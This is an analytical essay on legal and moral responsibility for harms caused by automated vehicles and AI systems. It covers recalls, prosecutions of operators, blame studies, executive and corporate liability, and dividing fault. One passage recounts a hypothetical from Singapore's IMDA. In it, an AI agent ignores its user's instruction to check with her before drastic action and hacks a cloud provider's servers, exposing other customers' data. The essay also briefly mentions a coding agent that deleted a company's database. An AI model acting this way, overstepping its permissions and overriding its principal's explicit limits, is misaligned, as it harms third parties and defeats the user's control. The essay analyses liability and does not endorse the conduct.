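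Austin's school district has reported thousands of these violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals do not show which group has the higher violation rate. A ticket may teach one driver to stop, whereas one update can correct every Waymo car or introduce the same error into all of them.

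### Who can take the cars off the road

While Waymo was working on the problem, Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations, asked it to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, and it asked again, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district could not order Waymo to stop, because Texas has barred local authorities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017.

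Waymo at first restricted its freeway driving on its own initiative, citing problems around construction zones in a recall filing published by NHTSA (2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later. In November several of its cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

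On 30 November, the motoring journalist Stephen Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It issued one recall because vehicles entered closed freeway lanes, and the other because they did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The power to keep cars off a road matters most when a problem has no fix yet, as was the case with one of these two.

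California did not need to find anyone culpable to use that power. Waymo still loses business under the bar until it can show that its cars are safe on freeways, which gives it a reason to hurry that an NTSB recommendation does not.

Stopping the cars can harm people too. Fortune reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Outsiders can check the crashes against the reports NHTSA publishes, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage. If the figure is roughly right, taking every Waymo car off the road would probably lead to more injuries, because passengers would go back to human drivers. That is a good argument against a general ban, but a much weaker one against keeping the cars off freeways, or away from school buses for a few hours a day, until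 someone other than Waymo has checked the repair.

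## Punishing the person closest to the machine

A regulator can order a repair without deciding who is to blame, but a prosecutor needs a defendant. After the Tempe crash, the two obvious candidates were Uber, which had built the driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to be watching the road. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

### Two decisions in Arizona

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 the county attorney there, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office did not explain why, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*. She may have thought that the evidence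 was too weak or that no Arizona crime fitted what Uber had done. She made the decision more than eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation and criticised Uber's safety culture.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said the letter did not exonerate Uber. Wamsley adds in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that prosecutors could still have pursued individual managers or employees.

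Polk did recommend that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

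Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone resting on her knee, while the television show played on a second phone on the passenger seat. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the judge she "had one job and one job only". But Uber had also assigned her the note-taking, although the tablet's log shows that she was not doing it just before the crash.

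### A Tesla on Autopilot

California prosecutors faced a similar choice after a crash on 29 December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when his car left a freeway near Los Angeles and ran a red light at 74 mph. It hit a Honda Civic and killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partially automated car.

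The Tesla driver pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He could have spent more than seven years in prison but received two years' probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The sentence included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

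In December 2023 a court ordered Riad to pay $23,000 in restitution. That same week, Fortune (2023) reported, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective system for making sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. The recall shows that the criminal court and NHTSA were both dealing with inattention, but the court placed the duty to fix it on the driver and NHTSA placed it on Tesla. The recall does not prove that a better system would have prevented Riad's crash.

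The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, thought both Tesla and the driver, Riad, should face harsher consequences. Her view is consistent, because a driver's guilt doesn't make the carmaker innocent.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can similarly absorb blame, but protect the technology. People hold the nearest operator responsible for a failure that the operator had only limited control over.

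One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. News reports focused on the pilots. Some mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

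Elish argues that this happens partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only component that malfunctioned. Uber's design had a similar effect. Its engineers had limited what the software could do in an emergency and relied on the operator for the rest, so many software failures would also look like operator failures.

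Elish does not think this happens with every automated system. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. In Tempe, video of Vasquez looking down was on television within days. Two months before the NTSB described the software's failures, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault.

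Vasquez had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of Elaine Herzberg, the woman who died, during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was up to 350 feet (107 metres) away. In a test at the same time of night, a police officer could make out a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew whom to look for, so the test shows that the street was bright enough to see a pedestrian, but not how quickly an ordinary driver would have reacted.

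But the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and even braking too late to stop would have made the impact less severe. Vasquez also knew the company's rule against using phones. So it seems fair to blame her for something, and Elish's idea is a better criticism of the decision to charge nobody else. The idea would fit Vasquez much better if she had been watching the road and had half a second to respond.

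### How people divide blame between drivers and cars

Psychologists have tested whether people really go easier on the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked 786 Americans about a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In one scenario, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian, the monitor does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how far each had caused the death, from 0 to 100. These are the averages of the two ratings:

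| Main driver | Monitor | Main driver's rating | Monitor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The third row resembles the Tempe crash. The machine makes the same mistake in the third and fourth rows, but participants rated it 11 points lower in the third because a human was there to catch the mistake. Participants were not lenient towards machines in general. In another scenario, where only the monitor erred, by swerving into a pedestrian, they rated a machine monitor about as harshly as a human one (84 and 87).

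Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on carmakers when car and driver both fail, and that national safety rules might be necessary. This pattern of blame did not appear in a third study, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

It might be reasonable to blame the human more if they had a better chance of preventing the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people reason this way. They gave each of 250 participants one of five versions of a story in which a car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails, and the car crashes. The driver was attentive, briefly distracted or distracted for longer. Some of the distracted drivers had chosen to use the car's entertainment system, while others had let their minds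 wander.

Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not hold them less responsible for it. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower.

Part of this result is defensible, because a driver who reads the news, like the drunk driver, has caused his own inability to respond. But participants blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen a distraction, and they blamed even the attentive driver only about 10 points less than the distracted ones.

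Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found the opposite bias in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*. In two studies, 198 and 317 participants read about crashes caused by either a human driver or an automated car, and they blamed the automated car slightly more for the same mistakes.

The results probably differ mainly because nobody was monitoring the automated cars in these stories, so there was no human nearby to take the blame. The two papers still disagree about solo drivers, because Awad and colleagues found almost identical ratings for a human and a machine driving alone (both about 76). Experiments like these can't settle how much blame a machine gets in general, but they suggest that adding a human supervisor reduces it.

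The same may happen outside cars. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. The jurors often moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim instead of giving all of it to the company that deployed the AI. They did so in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

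That is a warning about laws like California's, which stop a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Such a law removes a bad defence, but it can't ensure that the blame goes to whoever designed the system.

### What the threat of prosecution can change

Punishing an operator can deter only what operators choose to do. Vasquez could have left her phones alone, and her conviction may have persuaded other operators to put theirs away. But operators don't choose to let their minds wander, and Beckers and colleagues cite research showing that minds tend to wander during monotonous tasks such as supervising automation. Drivers whose minds have wandered need time to work out what is happening, which they may not have in an emergency.

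Crash reports from China are consistent with this. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares crashes reported between 2015 and 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7 per cent of crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8 per cent of those involving other vehicles. Journalists may look harder for distraction when a car was steering itself, so the true difference could be smaller.

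In the invented delivery robot case, the grocery chain's employee was supervising ten robots on one screen. The threat of prison might stop her from reading a magazine, but it would not let her watch ten robots at once. It might also make her less willing to report near misses, which the developer needs to know about.

Uber's operators already faced a penalty for using their phones. In the year before the crash, the company caught 18 operators doing so, dismissing nine and retraining nine. But it rarely checked, and a harsher punishment does little if people don't expect to be caught.

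When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. It cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four. These measures help an operator whose attention drifts, as well as one tempted by a phone.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez 21 months later, so her prosecution cannot explain the changes. Fear of prosecution might have contributed, since Uber did not yet know that it would escape charges. But Uber had other reasons to act, because Arizona had suspended its testing and the company had settled with Herzberg's family.

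### Punishing executives instead

Executives, unlike operators, can decide to hire a second operator or turn the automatic brakes back on, which is an argument for threatening executives with punishment instead. Prosecutors would usually have to prove that an executive took part in a crime or knew about it, but American law makes an exception for some offences.

The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). Inspectors had found rats in a warehouse of a national supermarket chain whose president, John Park, had left sanitation to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction anyway, because a corporate officer can be guilty of a violation he took no part in if he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

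Park paid only a small fine, but the doctrine can lead to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, executives of an egg company that had sold contaminated eggs. *Jail Time for Not Knowing* (Crain, 2016) explains that prosecutors had not proved that the DeCosters knew about the contamination.

The *Park* doctrine began with food and drugs and has spread to clean water and clean air laws. It applies only if the company itself has broken the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *The War on Buckyballs*. It would have been hard to apply in Tempe, because Arizona set no safety rules for automated driving beyond existing laws when a person was inside the test car. No rule required a second operator, so removing one was not a violation that an executive could be held responsible for. To extend *Park* to AI developers, legislators would first have to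 create specific safety duties and make it a crime to breach them.

The main argument for punishing executives without proof that they knew of a danger is that knowledge is hard to prove. Just Security points out that where a crime requires someone to have acted knowingly or wilfully, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers. A rule that depends on knowledge also rewards executives for not asking questions. Under *Park*, the president of the robot company would gain nothing by avoiding reports of near misses at dusk. The company could pay a fine for its president, but it could not serve a prison sentence on the president's behalf.

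Critics think it is unjust to imprison people for offenses they did not know about. The Cato Institute objects that more than 300,000 regulations can trigger criminal sanctions, and that prosecutors have moved from seeking fines to seeking prison terms. A conviction also condemns the person convicted, which makes less sense if that person may have done nothing wrong.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that convicting careful developers along with careless ones would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and could discourage useful work. Slabe would therefore let a company avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

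The meaning of "power to prevent" is also unclear for AI. An executive can almost always prevent a harm by refusing to release the product, so if that counts, the defence of powerlessness would hardly ever succeed. If it doesn't count, an executive could say that nobody had the power to prevent behaviour nobody could predict, and the defence would succeed too often. Legislators could reduce this problem by attaching liability to particular duties, such as testing at dusk, instead of to whatever harm the system causes.

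Companies might also appoint someone to take the blame. Before the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations also had those duties. If the law punished whoever held the title of safety manager, a company might give the title to someone without the authority to stop a release. That person would be in a moral crumple zone too. Under *Park*, courts look at an officer's actual authority, which guards against this to some extent.

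Prosecutors with evidence of intent can already charge people who run AI companies. In April 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of two former executives of iLearningEngines, an AI education company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the two deceived investors and lenders about the company's finances, not that the company's AI hurt anyone.

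A Shanghai court sentenced the developers of Alien Chat, a chatbot app, for configuring it to bypass safeguards, ComplexDiscovery reports. The appeal court postponed its hearing to get expert opinions on how far the developers' instructions had caused the chatbot's obscene output, according to HaystackID. Even when prosecutors have someone to punish, they may need to trace the harm to that person's decisions.

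A law could punish executives for serious negligence, a middle option between requiring knowledge and requiring no fault at all. Slabe worked on Australian laws under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. A similar law for AI would not protect the president of the robot company merely because he had never heard of the daylight tests. The court would ask whether a careful president would have found out about them.

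## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

The president of the robot company is only one of the people who helped cause the woman's injury. Contractors labelled the pictures from which the software learned to recognise pedestrians, an engineer raised the threshold, and the grocery chain put one employee in charge of ten robots. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He wrote that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

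Thompson preferred to examine what each person did, and objected to blaming either whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because everyone in the organisation could say so, and then nobody would be responsible. He thinks this approach can identify more culprits than people usually suppose, but their faults may still add up to much less than the harm.

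### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing. One was "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a system. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that all four persist in machine learning, though not to the same degree.

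The problem of many hands has grown. In 1996, software companies already used modules that other companies had written. Developers now also reuse whole trained models, which many people helped build and which may work badly for some purposes.

Machine learning has also made it more plausible to call errors inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses one, its makers can say it is performing exactly as promised. But someone decided that 94 per cent was good enough and can be asked why. Many computer scientists worked on correcting discrimination by algorithms, though they could have dismissed it as unavoidable too.

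Blaming the computer has become harder, at least in court. The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected that defence, and California has banned a version of it. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that companies can scapegoat the human user instead, as they think has happened with Tesla's Autopilot.

Companies still often avoid liability for the AI systems they own by disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service and citing trade secrets to keep auditors out. The European Union is narrowing this gap with its revised Product Liability Directive. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

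### Floridi's responsibility without fault

Sometimes many people contribute to a harm even though none of them does anything wrong. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that traditional ethics neglects such cases because it focuses on bad intentions. For example, Alice and Bob may each intend something different and harmless, but their actions together may cause a harm that neither intended.

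Floridi's solution borrows from the way engineers train neural networks, in which an algorithm passes an error back through the network and adjusts the connections that produced it. He proposes the following steps:

1. Identify the harm.
2. Identify everyone whose actions helped to cause it.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as fully responsible.
4. Correct what the group does, and repeat until the result is acceptable.

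People can escape responsibility by showing that they were not involved, and some may bear less of it than others. Everyone should know the rule in advance, so that they restrain one another before harm occurs.

Two Dutch cases illustrate the idea. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three riders in such a row fully responsible, not just the last to join, because any of them could easily have broken up the row. In 1931 the same court considered four boats moored side by side where the limit was three. It held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not have corrected the violation so easily.

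Floridi holds people responsible only if they helped cause the harm, but he does not require them to be at fault. The objection that he separates responsibility from anything a person did is therefore not quite right. He says the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish, but he accepts that the result can be unfair, since a person may be responsible for something they could not have prevented. In those cases the objection succeeds, at least against blaming the person.

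The Dutch rulings support a narrower principle than Floridi's, because both depended on who could easily have corrected the situation. This is close to Thompson's test of whether a person could have acted otherwise. By this standard, the contractors who labelled pictures of pedestrians resemble the owners of the first three boats, while the manager who approved the threshold is more like one of the cyclists.

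Making everyone fully responsible could also have bad effects. Floridi expects more people to call for caution, but admits that they may become too cautious. He also admits that a junior employee risks more by objecting than a successful executive does. Thompson fears instead that if everyone is responsible, no one will act. He would appoint independent, knowledgeable overseers to find and correct an organisation's weaknesses, though he acknowledges that this solves the problem of many hands by adding more people. If the overseers neglected this duty, it would be clear whom to blame.

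### What each company can control and see

The people who contribute to an AI product often work for different companies. This table draws mainly on *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The paper does not list data suppliers separately.

| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see or control |
|---|---|---|
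| Data supplier | Which examples it collects and how it labels them | Which models learn from them, and for what purpose |
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | How others adapt the model and what they use it for |
| Company that builds on the model | Added instructions, tools, approval steps, tests of the finished product | The model's underlying behaviour, and how far customers rely on the product |
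| Deployer | The task, access to data, human oversight | Flaws in the product's design |
| User | Requests, approvals, whether to rely on the result | Flaws in the design, and instructions that others have added |

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that human decisions lie behind every stage, beginning with the goal the developer trains the model to pursue. A developer shapes what a chatbot says without choosing its exact words, just as someone who makes a die chooses how many sides it has and how to weight them, but not how it lands. Hilbert would assign more responsibility to a party the more specifically it intended the output, or the more clearly it should have foreseen that kind of harm.

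This is a good reason to think there is always someone to question. But a court could not use it to decide whether a developer's share of the responsibility should be 30 or 60 per cent, and Hilbert lists the division of shares as a remaining problem.

Responsibility is harder to divide because each company sees little of the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. Researchers call this limit the "accountability horizon", as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains. For example, every company in the chain can add hidden instructions to a language model, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that deployers and users are often unaware of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may not exist until components from different companies interact.

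The records are also split among the contributors. According to *LAAF*, the model developer has the test reports, the company that builds on the model has the application logs, and the deployer has the audit trails. An investigator may need all three sets to explain one accident.

### How contracts move the risk

Contracts can move the cost of a harm to a company that could not have prevented it. Suppose the grocery chain has agreed to reimburse the robot's developer for any damages the developer has to pay. The injured woman never signed that contract, so she can still sue the developer. But the chain bears the cost, although only the developer can change the threshold. If the chain goes bankrupt, it can reimburse little, and the developer has to cover the rest.

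Companies with more bargaining power can also disclaim liability to their customers. The lawyers and officials whom IMDA consulted worried that each company would pass the risk to the next until it reached the user. But contracts between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). And under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider.

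If no contract settles who is liable, an injured person usually has to prove negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on how English law would apply to harm caused by AI. A company that develops a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable if others use it in ways that were unforeseeable or poorly tested.

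Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A general-purpose agent's autonomy therefore makes its developer more likely to be liable, but the developer may not know what people will use the agent for, which makes liability less likely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is more pessimistic, and found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*.

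### When the company most at fault cannot pay

In a hypothetical case from IMDA's paper, a woman named Alice asks an AI agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with a cloud provider, whose service is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to check with her before doing anything drastic, but it reasons that she is asleep and the class may fill up. It hacks into the provider's servers, causing further disruption and exposing other customers' documents. Some of those customers have their identities stolen.

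The paper leaves open whether anyone was negligent. Suppose the loss is $10 million and a court divides the fault by percentages, as a jury did in a case over a Tesla crash. The court assigns 60 per cent to the company that built the agent, 30 per cent to the model developer and 10 per cent to the supplier of the tool that operates the web browser. The company that built the agent is insolvent and pays nothing.

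If each party owes only its own share, the victims collect $4 million and bear the other $6 million. Under joint and several liability, any party at fault owes the victims the whole $10 million and can then try to recover the others' shares. The missing $6 million therefore falls on the solvent parties. A court might divide it between them three to one, in proportion to their fault, or leave it with whichever one the victims sued.

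| Who ultimately bears the loss, in $ million | Victims | Agent's builder | Model developer | Tool supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, under either rule | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Builder insolvent, own share only | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Builder insolvent, joint and several, missing share divided | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Builder insolvent, joint and several, victims sue only the developer | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
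| Builder insolvent, joint and several, victims sue only the tool supplier | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The two rules differ only when someone cannot pay or the victims cannot reach them. That possibility gives companies a reason to check on one another before anything goes wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of this accident each year, and the builder would always be insolvent afterwards. If the court divides the builder's unpaid share among the other defendants, joint and several liability raises the model developer's expected cost from $30,000 a year to $75,000. The developer could therefore justify spending up to $45,000 a year to make sure the builder had enough insurance.

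The developer could also ask to see the builder's safety tests and cut off the builder's access to the model if the tests were poor. This works only if the model runs on servers the developer controls. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who is building on it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that downloadable models make it harder to decide who should pay.

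If each party owes only its own share, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the builder can pay. The victims, who are the cloud provider's customers, do have a reason to care, but they never chose the agent and had no chance to inspect the company that built it. Large companies may gain by leaving the riskiest work to small firms that can't afford to pay damages.

Joint and several liability can be very harsh on minor contributors. The tool supplier was only 10 per cent at fault and has little power over the builder, but it could lose $7 million. A legislature could reduce this problem by holding a party liable for the whole only if it has at least, say, 25 per cent of the fault. The developer would then bear $9 million and the tool supplier $1 million.

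Joint and several liability partly meets Nissenbaum's objection that once one party pays, the others need not answer for the harm. A developer that has paid $10 million has a reason to prove what the others did wrong. It has much less reason to investigate an insolvent builder, from which it can recover nothing.

### Agents and chatbots built on another company's technology

US courts have begun to allow claims against companies other than the one that dealt with the victim. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot. Hilbert reports that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks, although it had no direct part in deploying the chatbot. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory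 that Workday's AI tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Workday could therefore be directly liable along with the employers. Neither ruling found the supplier liable or determined what its share would be.

After other incidents, it has been unclear even whom to sue. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. The company recovered its data from its cloud provider's backups, but Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* says it is still unclear who is legally responsible when an agent causes such harm.

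The problem becomes harder when agents from several developers give one another instructions. Srinivasan (2026) wants every handoff between them to leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She suggests that legislators choose among joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Hilbert takes the US Superfund law on polluted sites as his model. As he describes it, that law makes each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise.

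A presumption would spare victims from working out what went wrong inside several companies' software. But if the coordinating agent came from a start-up with no money, victims would win their case and still go unpaid. IMDA's paper considers having one party pay the victims first and recover the money from the others later, and suggests choosing that party partly by its ability to pay. Victims would then not have to wait while the companies argued over the logs, which could take years.

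## Holding the company responsible as a single agent

When the faults of individual contributors add up to much less than the harm, one way to account for the rest is to hold the company itself responsible, in addition to anyone who works there.

### How a company can decide what its members reject

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies act intentionally. Each has what he called an internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart showing who decides what and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. A director might vote for a cheaper sensor because a friend sells it. If the vote follows the rules, the company has still chosen the sensor, and its policies may give it a different reason for doing so, such as cutting costs.

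A sceptic can reply that "the company's reason" is just a convenient way of describing what the directors did. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) tries to answer this. They count a group as an agent if it has goals and beliefs about the world, and can act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. To be fit for blame, the group must also face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them.

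People who treat a company as a single agent use voting examples to show that a group's beliefs can be its own. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes one in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if she thinks the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
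|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

They unanimously reject the proposal if they vote on it directly, but if they vote on the three questions and follow the results, the group gives up the pay rise against every member's judgement.

The same can happen in court. In Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must grant a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground, so the court refuses it if the judges vote on each ground separately.

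A group that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself. The employees, as a group, would hold that the danger is serious, the measure works and the cost is bearable, yet refuse to pay. To stay consistent, a group sometimes has to adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject. List and Pettit infer that nobody can work out a group's view on a question from its members' views on that question.

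Suppose the three members of the robot company's safety board vote separately on whether the tests were adequate, whether the remote supervisors are attentive enough and whether fewer needless stops would be worth the risk. If they vote as shown in the table, the company raises the threshold to 70 per cent even though all three members would have refused. After the accident, each can truthfully say they thought it was a bad idea.

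The example does not clear the members completely, because they can still be asked why they accepted such a procedure. Alexander and Morley (2021) also argue in *Accounting for groups* that the axioms behind List and Pettit's argument do not naturally describe how groups form judgements. Directors, for instance, usually talk before they vote and may change their answers. Even so, the example shows that a group can make a bad decision without any of its members having decided badly.

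### No soul to damn

Many people think that only human beings can deserve blame. A company feels no guilt, and Sparrow's requirement that whoever is punished must be able to suffer would rule out punishing companies as well as robots. A penalty on a company also falls on shareholders, workers and customers who may have done nothing wrong.

Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents. An agent is conversable, roughly, if others can reason with it and hold it to what it says. A company can receive a complaint, admit that it was wrong and change its policy, which a delivery robot cannot do. This is a good reason to condemn a company and demand answers from it, but a weaker reason to think that it deserves to suffer, since Pettit's argument does not show that companies have feelings.

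Even if a company deserves punishment, it may be hard to punish. An eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, Edward Thurlow, is said to have complained that a corporation has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked. The American law professor John Coffee took up the complaint in 1981. A court cannot jail a company or make it pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent, no fine the company can pay would make the crime unprofitable on average. Large fines also tend to harm employees, who may lose their jobs.

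In *No Soul To Damn*, Coffee (1981) argued for punishing both the firm and the individual decision-maker. The paper evaluates several remedies, including adverse publicity and an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. Existing shareholders then own less of the company, but it keeps the money it needs to pay its staff.

### Whose acts and knowledge count

Before a court can convict a company, it has to decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. US federal courts use a doctrine called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty of an employee's crime if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

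English courts traditionally judged a company's guilt by the few people senior enough to be its "directing mind". Under this test, the prosecution of the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* failed. The ferry had left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty of manslaughter, so the judge directed the jury to acquit the company as well. Parliament responded in 2007 with an offence that depends on how senior managers organise a company's activities.

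Some courts decide what a company knew by adding up what its different employees knew. A US appeals court allowed this in 1987 in a case against the Bank of New England. By this method, the robot company would count as knowing that its tests had missed a danger if one employee had read about near misses at dusk and another knew that all the tests took place in daylight. But adding up employees' knowledge does not give the company an intention that none of them had.

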